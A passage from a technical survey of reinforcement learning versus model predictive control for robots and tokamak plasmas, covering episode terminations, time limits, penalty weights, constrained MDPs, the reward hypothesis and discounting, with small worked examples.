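*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods on a humanoid robot, so it contains both kinds of boundary. The MPC problem sets the first state equal to the robot's current state. The training program instead draws a starting state from a distribution, and it ends the episode with a reward of −100 if the velocity, orientation or height of the robot's body deviates too far.

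The distribution of starting states matters because the learner maximises its average return over that distribution. MPC can solve from any measured state, while a network is trained only on the states that its training episodes reached. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained plasma controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. For some of them, each simulated episode began with different plasma temperatures and coil currents shifted by up to 100 amperes. On the real machine, they ran one controller for 3 seconds instead of 0.5, longer than in training. It kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer boundary moved closer to the wall. They attributed this to higher plasma pressure and the controller's lower coil currents.

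Designers also choose starting states to speed up learning. One task on the TCV tokamak takes the plasma through several shapes in sequence, and a learner that always starts from the first shape has to master the early shapes before it can practise the later ones. Tracey and colleagues split the task into three parts and started some of the simulators at the beginning of each part. The time needed to reach a reward of 96 out of 100 fell from about 40 hours to about 10.

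The artificial starts risked teaching a policy to drive the coil currents up hard near the end of a part, because the currents jump to new values at each boundary and the reset would remove the consequences. Tracey and colleagues did not see this happen, which they attribute to the simulators that still ran the whole task.

### When adding a constant changes the best policy

Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to every reward in an episode of $T$ steps. The new return is

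$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k (r_k + c) \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k r_k + c\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k r_k + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

where the last step sums a geometric series. With $\gamma = 1$ the added term is simply $cT$.

If every policy has the same $T$, every return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. This also holds for a task that never ends, where the added amount is $c/(1-\gamma)$. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) uses this fact in training a model car. It subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which shifts all values equally and makes learning more stable.

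If the policy can influence $T$, the added amount differs between policies. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

Suppose a knock sends the cart towards the end of the track. Recovering takes 20 steps at a cost of 0.5 each, for a return of −10. Driving off the track takes 3 steps at a cost of 1 each, for a return of −3, and then the episode ends. Without discounting, the best policy is to leave the track, even though each step costs more. A penalty of more than 7 for leaving would make recovery the better choice. Adding a constant $c = 0.5$ to the reward at each step would too, because recovering would then score 0 and leaving −1.5.

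The optimal control version of the cart doesn't have this fault, because its horizon lasts 50 steps whatever the cart does, and the position limits rule out leaving anyway. In the reward version, the penalty needed to discourage leaving depends on the situation. If recovery took 40 steps at the same cost per step, the penalty would have to be more than 17.

The opposite fault appears when the designer rewards the cart for staying on the track. Suppose every step earns 1, and reaching the mark ends the episode with a bonus of 10. A cart that drives to the mark in 20 steps collects 30. A cart that hovers beside the mark until the time-out at 50 steps collects 50, and one that hovers and then moves onto the mark at the last step collects 60. Without discounting, raising the bonus doesn't make it best to arrive promptly, because the cart can always wait and collect the same bonus at the end.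 A penalty for each step does, as in the free-final-time problem. But then the cart may again do better by leaving the track early, unless the penalty for leaving is large enough.

### What a finished episode is worth

Both faults come from a convention, common in reinforcement-learning texts, of treating the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of zero forever. Ending the episode is therefore worse than continuing when the other rewards are positive, and better when they are negative.

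*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that this convention distorts imitation learning, in which the designer supplies expert demonstrations instead of writing a reward. A network called a discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert, and the policy receives a higher reward for steps with a higher $D$. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so it encourages the policy to stay in the episode. Another, $\log D$, is never positive, so it encourages the policy to end the episode early. Both effects occur regardless of what the expert did.

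Their smallest example has three states. The expert moves from the first to the second and from there to the goal, where the episode ends. With the positive formula and a fully trained discriminator, the first move gets a reward of about 0.30, the move to the goal about 0.48, and a move backwards roughly zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route has a return of 0.77. A policy that steps back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal has a return of 1.06, so the imitation reward gives a higher return for a detour the expert never took.

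The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for every step it stays upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 everywhere, so that the reward contained no information about the expert, and the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score. In tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 demonstrations.

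They fix this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state, so that ending the episode earns more when the expert's episodes also end that way. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out the drawback that the change makes a finite task infinite and requires extra software around each environment. In a hand-written reward like the cart's, the penalty $C$ and the bonus $B$ serve the same purpose as this learned reward, since each sets the value of one way of finishing.

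### Two kinds of time limit

To make the cart hover until the last step, the controller needs an input that identifies that step, and the cart's position and velocity don't. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that how to treat a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task or only part of the training.

If the time limit is part of the task, the remaining time is part of the state and the policy has to observe it. Optimal control has long accounted for this by indexing the cost-to-go $C_k$ by the step $k$, because the best command in a given state can depend on how many steps are left. Pardo and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B. Waiting in A gives no reward. Jumping to B gives a reward of 1, but there is no way back and every later step in B gives a reward of −1. The best policy jumps at the last possible step,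 but a policy that can't observe the remaining time can do no better than stay in A forever.

A clock also lets a policy adjust its risks. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a slow queue and has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5, while overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% chance of a crash. The policy that observed the remaining time learned to choose between the two according to the time and distance left. Without the clock, training produced a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves that varied with the random seed.

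On Hopper, a standard benchmark, with episodes of 300 steps, the policy with a clock learned to hop forward and then dive at the end to gain distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". Without a clock or discounting, training was unstable, and one resulting behaviour was to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright, much as the hovering cart did.

The dive is right for a 300-step race, but it is a fault in a robot that should keep going, because the robot would fall on the next step. If the time limit exists only to give the learner fresh starting states, the learner should treat a time-out as an interruption. Most algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, which means that they use their own estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards they haven't yet seen. The target for the value of a state is then

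$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended,} \\ r + \gamma \hat V(x') & \text{otherwise, including at a time-out.} \end{cases}$$

A common mistake is to use the first line at time-outs as well. A cart that is half a metre from the mark when time runs out then gets a target that leaves out everything after that step, while the same cart mid-episode gets a normal target. Without the time as an input, the network can't distinguish the two cases, so it learns something between the two targets.

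Pardo and colleagues compared the treatments on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted three steps.

| Treatment of the time-out | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| As an end, with no clock | Always head for the nearest goal, even if there is no time to reach it |
| As an end, with a clock | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
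| As an interruption | Always head for the goal worth 50 |

The policy with a clock is optimal for a three-step task, and the policy that treats time-outs as interruptions is optimal for a task without a time limit. The policy in the first row isn't optimal for either task.

The correction matters more on longer tasks. With bootstrapping at time-outs, Hopper trained on 200-step episodes and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and tests lasted 1,000, and the corrected version reached far more targets than the standard one. The correction also helped algorithms that reuse stored experience. How often time-outs occur depends on the current policy, so old records become misleading if the learner treats time-outs as real endings. On one grid task, storing more experience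 had made learning much worse, and the correction removed most of that effect.

Similar mistakes can affect the evaluation of a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a "truncation bias" in tests of robot arms, where counting every timed-out attempt as one that would never have succeeded makes the policy look worse than it is. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs training episodes past the nominal limit until the remaining discounted rewards are too small to matter. If rewards are at most 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and an error of 1 is acceptable, this takes about 460 extra steps.

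### Termination rules for robots and plasmas

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a four-legged robot in thousands of parallel simulations. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022) trained the TCV tokamak controllers that Tracey and colleagues later improved. Their boundary rules and those for the humanoid are as follows.

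| | Start | Failure that ends the episode | Reward for failing | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Rudin and colleagues) | Middle of a terrain tile, harder if the robot did well before | Body touches the terrain | None | 20 seconds |
| Humanoid (Jeon and colleagues) | Drawn from a distribution | Large deviation in the body's velocity, orientation or height | −100 | Fixed number of steps |
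| Plasma in TCV (Degrave and colleagues) | Plasma state at handover, reconstructed from an earlier experiment | A quantity such as a coil current passes its limit | Large negative reward | 0.2, 0.5 or 1 second |

None of the nine reward terms that Rudin and colleagues list punishes a crash directly. A robot that crashes loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, so this deters falling only while that reward is positive. They bootstrap at the 20-second time-out but not at crashes, because the value network can learn to predict a crash from the robot's state but doesn't receive the elapsed time as an input. This raised the total reward by about 10 to 20%. At the time, the widely used Gym interface did not separate the two kinds of ending, but newer software often does. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up these calculations, uses a next-state value of zero at a termination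 and a supplied value when training cuts an episode short, which is usually called a truncation.

For the plasma, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which is then scaled so that a perfect second of control earns 100. Rewards that are never negative act as a survival bonus. That suits this task because the controller should hold the plasma for the whole period and no goal ends the episode early. In a shutdown, by contrast, the plasma's final state matters most. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* describes using reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns that start from uncertain conditions and should end at low current and low stored energy. After a few trials, five consecutive high-performance experiments ended that way, though the paper cautions that the sample is small.

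Some events are neither an end nor a time-out. The model car that Honda and colleagues trained on a real track often hit the wall, backed away under a separate controller and drove on. If the learner treats the collision as an end, it discards all the reward the car earns afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average recovery of 38 steps in simulation, the delay should reduce the value of that reward by only about a third. Honda and colleagues call the extra loss a "hidden collision penalty", since it appears nowhere in the reward function. It grows as recovery gets faster, because the discarded reward would have come sooner. Treating the collision as a time-out has the opposite effect, because it ignores the recovery delay, and the resulting policy drove so aggressively that it crashed in every simulated test.

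Their method discounts the later reward by the actual recovery time. On one simulated track, its average return was 140, compared with 53 when collisions counted as ends and 11 when they counted as time-outs. But discounting by recovery time alone gave only 47, and the gain appeared only when they also subtracted the average reward. On the real track, the car averaged 2.0 m/s with their method and 1.4 m/s with collisions as ends, but they trained each version only once. With a different learning algorithm, the method improved the return on two of three simulated tracks and lowered it on the third.

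## Can one number per step express limits that must not be crossed?

In the reward version of the cart problem, the designer has to choose the size of the penalty $C$ for leaving the track. MPC needs no such penalty because it treats the ends of the track as constraints. A reward function adds gains and penalties together, so a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. A penalty can still sometimes enforce a constraint, and a problem with one unknown shows when.

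### A target of 2 and a limit of 1

Suppose a controller chooses one number $u$ to minimise the cost $(u-2)^2$, subject to $u \le 1$. It would choose 2 if there were no limit, but with the limit it chooses 1, where the cost is 1.

Every active limit has a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable cost would fall if the designer loosened the limit slightly. With a limit of $b$ instead of 1, the best cost is $(b-2)^2$. At $b = 1$, this cost falls at a rate of 2 as $b$ increases, so the multiplier is 2.

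Now replace the limit with a linear penalty, which charges $w$ for each unit of excess:

$$\text{minimise } (u-2)^2 + w \max(0,\, u-1).$$

Above the limit, the derivative is $2(u-2) + w$, which is zero at $u = 2 - w/2$. A weight of 1 gives $u = 1.5$, so the controller exceeds the limit and incurs the penalty. Any weight of 2 or more gives exactly $u = 1$. Optimisation researchers call this an exact penalty, because a finite weight gives the same answer as the constrained problem.

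A quadratic penalty, $w \max(0, u-1)^2$, gives $u = (2+w)/(1+w)$ instead. This is above 1 for every finite weight, because the penalty for a small enough excess, which is proportional to its square, is less than the gain, which is roughly proportional to the excess itself.

| Weight $w$ | $u$ with a linear penalty | $u$ with a quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
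| 99 | 1 | 1.01 |

According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the penalty weight goes to infinity. Certain penalties with a kink at the limit can match it at a finite weight, under further conditions.

Even if the penalty has the right shape, its weight must be at least as large as the multiplier, which depends on the solution. If the target moves from 2 to 5, the multiplier rises from 2 to 8, and the weight of 2 that was just large enough now gives $u = 4$. A robot has many limits and meets many situations, so to choose the weights, its designer would need to know the multipliers before solving the problem that determines them.

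One way to express a limit in a single reward is to make the penalty for crossing it enormous. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Control under Physical Constraints* (2025) gives any action that breaks its limit a lower reward than any other action could earn, so the best policy never breaks it. This works if the designer knows the bounds of the reward and the controller can avoid violations with certainty. If outcomes depend on chance, the controller will accept a higher risk of violation for enough extra reward. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, it will accept an extra 1% chance of leaving the track in return for any gain above 10.

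Very large penalties also make training harder. *CSPO* warns that they can make the gradient noisier and the behaviour overly cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes a similar problem with bonuses for reaching a required final state. The learner may neglect the requirement if the bonus is too small, but too large a bonus risks numerical instability and may lead the learner to neglect everything else.

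### When MPC has no plan within the limits

Besides an accurate model, MPC needs a plan that satisfies every limit. Such a plan may not exist, as with the cart that had worn brakes. A solver with only hard constraints would then report the problem as infeasible and return no usable command.

Engineers therefore often soften the limits on the state. If the original limit is $c(x_k, u_k) \le 0$, they replace it with

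$$c(x_k, u_k) \le \sigma_k, \qquad \sigma_k \ge 0,$$

and add $w\sigma_k$ to the cost. The slack variable $\sigma_k$ measures how far the plan exceeds the limit at step $k$. With a large enough weight, the solver would tell the cart to brake fully, with a predicted overshoot of about 5 centimetres.

The slack term is the linear penalty from the small example. If $w$ is large enough, MPC respects the limit in its predictions whenever some plan can. If $w$ is too small, MPC may cross the limit to lower the other terms in the cost function, even when a safe plan exists. Softened MPC therefore brings back the problem of choosing a weight, although the solver doesn't have to estimate the effect of a large penalty from noisy trials.

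Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, add a constraint that acts before the controller reaches the limit. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The constraint is

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\omega)\, h(x_k),$$

with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\omega = 0.2$, a controller 1 metre from the wall must still be at least 0.8 metres away at the next step. It has to slow down as it approaches, even if its horizon is too short to include the collision. But a motor with limited force can't always comply, so the researchers add slack variables here too, and they state that they can't guarantee a feasible problem at every later step.

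They then use reinforcement learning to adjust $\omega$ and the terminal cost, adding a penalty for using slack to the training cost. In a simulation with one fixed obstacle and a one-step look-ahead, training reduced the total cost of a run from 21,892 to 6,627 when a neural network set $\omega$. In a harder simulation with two moving obstacles and a fixed one, the untrained controller hit a moving obstacle even though its optimisation problem contained the barrier constraint. After training, it slowed down earlier and went round the obstacle. The controller's model matched the simulated system exactly in these tests, so they don't show how well the method works when the model has errors.

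### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning can also keep limits separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions $c_i$, each with its own limit $d_i$:

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_i(x_k, u_k)\right] \le d_i .$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return. A cost might be the energy used in a step, or 1 whenever a joint goes out of range and 0 otherwise.

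The Lagrangian method is a common way to solve such a problem. It uses a penalty, but the algorithm sets the weight $\lambda$ during training. With one limit, it works as follows.

1. Set $\lambda$ to zero.
2. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy, recording rewards and costs separately.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
4. Compare the average cost with the limit and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare.
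5. Repeat from step 2.

In the small example with $\eta = 1$ and $u$ fully optimised in each round, the algorithm moves $\lambda$ through 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, the multiplier that the designer couldn't know beforehand. The corresponding values of $u$ are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and on towards 1.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best weight gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem, provided that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. However, a controller trained with that weight can still break a limit. Suppose a robot can take a fast route that earns 10 and uses 200 joules, or a slow one that earns 4 and uses 100 joules, and its average use may not exceed 150 joules. The best policy takes each route half the time and earns 7 on average. At the best weight, 0.06 per joule, both routes score the same, so the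 robot could take the fast route every time and exceed the limit.

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per joule, the fast route scores $10 - 200\lambda$ and the slow one $4 - 100\lambda$. The learner should always take the fast route when $\lambda$ is below 0.06 and always take the slow one when it is above 0.06. At exactly 0.06, both routes and every mixture of them score −2, so the penalised reward doesn't favour the half-and-half policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed weight always solves the constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise notes that the optimal multiplier may provide little information about the optimal policy.

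A limit on expected cost also does not bound the cost of a single run. The half-and-half robot meets its limit of 150 joules on average, but half of its runs use 200. A limit of 0.01 collisions per run allows a crash in one run out of a hundred. The limit applies to the finished policy, so the robot may exceed it many times during training, while $\lambda$ is still too small. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which adapts penalty weights while a robot learns to walk, states that no method yet guarantees near-zero violations during learning.

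A designer can limit the cost of each run by including the remaining budget in the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget shrinks. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, which applies a penalty proportional to the whole accumulated cost at the step where the budget runs out. But this makes the reward jump suddenly at that step, and the value function has to learn the jump.

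### Walking robots trained with constraints

Rewards for walking robots often have ten or more terms, many of which stand in for limits on joints, motors and contacts. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, kept three reward terms (following the commanded velocity, low torque and smooth commands) and turned the rest into 11 constraints. In simulation, they trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms, and changed only one reward weight from robot to robot. They also adjusted some of the limits, for example to suit a robot's size.

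A logarithmic barrier is an alternative to the Lagrangian method. For each constraint, it adds $\log(d - J_C)/t$ to the objective, where $J_C$ is the policy's cost, $d$ is the limit on that cost, and $t$ sets how steep the barrier is. This term falls toward negative infinity as the cost approaches the limit. An untrained policy usually starts beyond the limit, where the logarithm is undefined, so the algorithm first sets the limit just above the policy's current cost and tightens it as the policy improves.

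Kim and colleagues compared penalties with constraints on a simulated robot that touched the ground with its body, slipped and didn't trot. With penalties, an engineer needed nine rounds of training and adjustment to fix all three faults. Raising the weight on slipping to 10,000 cut the slip speed to 0.05 m/s but lowered the velocity reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineer had to reduce the weight. Adding a reward for the right gait then made the slipping slightly worse. With constraints, three rounds were enough, one per fault, and the final controller had a higher velocity reward (0.92 against 0.87) and less slip (0.09 m/s against 0.12). The comparison covers a single scenario and comes from the developers of the constraint method. The number of rounds also depends on how much the engineer changes the weights each time, here mostly by factors of 100.

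The constraints also carried over better to another robot. Penalties tuned for one four-legged robot produced a controller that followed commands poorly on a robot twice as heavy, while the constraint version performed about as well on both. In about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data from a real robot, the violation rates were 0.7% for joint angles, 0.1% for joint speeds and 0.2% for torques, compared with an allowed rate of 2.5% for each. Kim and colleagues allowed a small rate of violations because zero is hard to achieve when the policy and the environment are random. A controller that satisfies these constraints therefore still sometimes exceeds a joint's range.

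Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", use a graded version of the rule that ends an episode at a failure. Each violation gives a termination probability $\delta$, and the algorithm multiplies all rewards from that step on by $1 - \delta$:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i \min\left(1,\ \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ is the highest probability that constraint $i$ can cause. For hard constraints, such as hitting the ground with the knees, $p_i$ is 1. For soft ones, such as torque, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. A violation with $\delta = 0.25$ therefore removes a quarter of the reward the robot would otherwise have received from then on, so the penalty is larger when the robot has more future reward to lose.

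The gradation was essential. When Chane-Sane and colleagues ended the future reward at every violation, or made all the constraints hard, the robot learned nothing. An untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it received no reward to learn from. With graded terminations, the robot exceeded its torque limit of 3 newton-metres 0.5% of the time in simulation, compared with 8% for another constrained method, and it earned more reward.

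On a real obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform, the robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. In another version, which stated the walking task itself as a constraint, the algorithm traded the torque limit against the task, so the robot succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applied the method to Bolt, a two-legged robot without proper feet, and transferred the policy from simulation to the real machine. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identified a problem with the method: the factor $1 - \delta$ shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so breaking a limit can improve the robot's score. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 in energy penalties,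 for a total of −2. If the robot also breaks a limit with $\delta = 0.5$, the step counts as only −1. The remedy is to make every reward term non-negative, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high power use.

The clearest failure of fixed penalties also involves energy. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, to walk at 0.1 m/s. They tried nine weights for an energy penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1. The lower weights didn't save enough energy, and the higher ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling. With the Lagrangian method and a limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode, training brought energy use to the limit and the robot stayed upright. They report that it used about a sixth as much energy as an MPC controller and less than half as much as the version trained with a penalty.

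A limit in joules is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but they still had to tune it with a search in which each attempt took about four hours. They used only two constraints, because training had trouble converging with more. Kim and colleagues used 11 on their two-legged robot, but they trained it with a different algorithm and tested it only in simulation.

Other recent work gives constraints a larger role. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) builds whole tasks from constraints and lets the algorithm set all the weights. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a model-based optimiser between the policy and the robot's motors. The optimiser follows the policy's motion subject to hard and soft constraints, which an engineer can define during training or at deployment. They tested it on a six-legged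 robot on stairs and snowy slopes. Like MPC, this design applies the limits while the robot is running, so it also depends on a model.

### The reward hypothesis

These methods keep limits separate from the reward for practical reasons, which leaves open whether a single reward could in principle express every goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

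Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step, and a discount factor that may vary by step, can together represent the goal exactly when the preferences meet five conditions.

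| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
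| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which makes it possible to split the value of a whole history into rewards for single steps.

A limit that must never be crossed conflicts with continuity. Suppose a designer prefers a fast trip to a slow one, and a slow trip to a collision. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast trip and the collision to be exactly as good as the slow trip. But a designer who accepts no risk of collision, however small, considers every such gamble worse than the slow trip, so no reward represents that preference. A large penalty may still produce the right behaviour if the controller can avoid collisions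 with certainty, because it then never has to weigh a small risk against a gain.

A limit on an average conflicts with independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small constrained decision process. The robot with two routes has the same problem. If its energy use may average at most 150 joules, its designer prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. But if the designer mixes each route with the slow one by tossing a fair coin, the preference reverses. Mixing the slow route with itself changes nothing, so it still earns 4, while mixing the fast route with the slow one earns 7 and averages exactly 150 joules, which is within the limit.

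### Tasks that no reward on the current state captures

A reward can also fail because the state leaves out something the task depends on. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. They defined tasks in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no such reward can express.

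One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The difficulty is easiest to see with a cart on a circular track, where the state is the cart's position and the designer accepts either always going clockwise or always going anticlockwise. If a reward makes both policies optimal, both directions are optimal at every position, because each policy visits every position. A cart that keeps reversing also chooses an optimal direction every time, so it gets the same return as the two acceptable policies.

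Adding the previous direction to the state solves the problem, because the designer can then reward the cart for keeping to that direction. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others resolves this type of counterexample by enlarging the state. The limit on rewards therefore applies to a given description of the state, which a designer can often change.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express only some of these sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known finite environment or reports that none exists. They also show that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which matters for designers who train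 a robot in one place and use it in another.

### The case for several objectives

An autonomous taxi must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and its designer may not know how many minutes of delay a small reduction in risk is worth. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each aim. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more tasks than a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that people can't compare or can't measure on a common scale.

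Bowling and colleagues reply that any goal that needs the extra expressive power breaks at least one of their conditions. Someone who rejects a single reward should therefore be able to say which condition to give up, and why. This reply is strong for the completeness condition, since the taxi has to act whether or not its designer has compared the aims. At an amber light it either brakes or drives on, and either choice trades safety against delay.

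The reply is weaker for independence. If the 150-joule limit is the average energy budget of a whole fleet, the designer has good reason to prefer a mixture of routes, because fast robots can use the energy that slow ones save. If it is the battery capacity of one robot, the designer needs a limit on each run, not on the average.

There is also a practical argument for keeping the objectives separate that doesn't depend on the axioms. Even when a suitable reward is proven to exist, the designer still has to find its weights. In Chane-Sane and colleagues' experiment, the torque limit of 3 newton-metres comes from the robot's motors and is the same on stairs and on flat ground. But the penalty weight needed to enforce that limit depends on the terrain, the task and every other term in the reward.

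## How does discounting change which controller is optimal?

Besides the rewards, penalties and limits, a reinforcement-learning designer has to choose the discount factor γ, which is also part of the objective. If γ is too low, the optimal controller for a sensible cost function may let the system become unstable, because the resulting damage comes late and is heavily discounted.

### Why reinforcement learning discounts

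One reason is to keep the return of an endless task finite. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a second reason, which concerns the Bellman operator. This is the calculation that replaces every value estimate with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. Applying the operator $\mathcal{T}$ to two sets of estimates $V$ and $W$ brings them closer together:

$$\max_x |\mathcal{T}V(x) - \mathcal{T}W(x)| \le \gamma \max_x |V(x) - W(x)| .$$

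Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. Applying it repeatedly leads to the correct values from any bounded starting guess. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to cut the largest error to 1% of its initial value. The same guarantee takes about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

Discounting also makes policy iteration easier to start. Policy iteration alternates between computing the current controller's cost and improving the controller, so the first controller must have a finite cost. Without discounting, this usually means that it must already stabilise the system. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues, 2024) shows that a stage cost that grows by a factor $a$ per step still has a finite discounted sum if $\gamma < 1/a$, so the first controller need not be stabilising.

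Classical regulators usually do without discounting because their cost is zero at the target, so the stage costs add up to a finite total if the state approaches the target fast enough. If the state runs away, the total is infinite, and minimising it excludes that controller. Discounting can make this total finite, in which case minimisation no longer excludes the controller.

### The discount factor as a horizon

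The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which engineers use as a rough horizon. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps. The weights shrink gradually, so a reward 100 steps ahead still counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

One hundred steps last 10 milliseconds at 10 kHz, the rate at which Degrave and colleagues ran their plasma controllers, but 2 seconds on a robot that receives 50 commands a second. Suppose a command will push a coil current past its limit 0.1 seconds from now. With γ = 0.99, discounting multiplies the penalty by about 0.00004 at 10 kHz, where the violation is 1,000 steps away, and by 0.95 at 50 Hz, where it is five steps away. A 2-second horizon at 10 kHz would need γ = 0.99995.

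A designer can therefore choose the horizon in physical time and compute γ from it. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) did this for controllers of a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which combustion waves circle a ring-shaped chamber. They set $\gamma = 1 - \Delta t / T_h$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between commands and $T_h$ is the horizon. Their command intervals ranged from 0.25 to 8 time units, so a fixed horizon of 10 units gave values of γ from 0.975 down to 0.2. The controllers trained better this way than with the same γ for every interval.

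A long horizon makes learning harder because more commands could have caused any given reward. Very fast controllers have the same difficulty, since γ approaches 1 as the time step shrinks and the contraction disappears. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) proves convergence bounds that still hold in this limit, but only for systems whose random motion is regular enough.

### Discounted LQR is LQR for a tamer system

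For linear systems with quadratic costs, the effect of γ can be worked out exactly. The discounted problem is to minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left( x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k \right), \qquad x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k .$$

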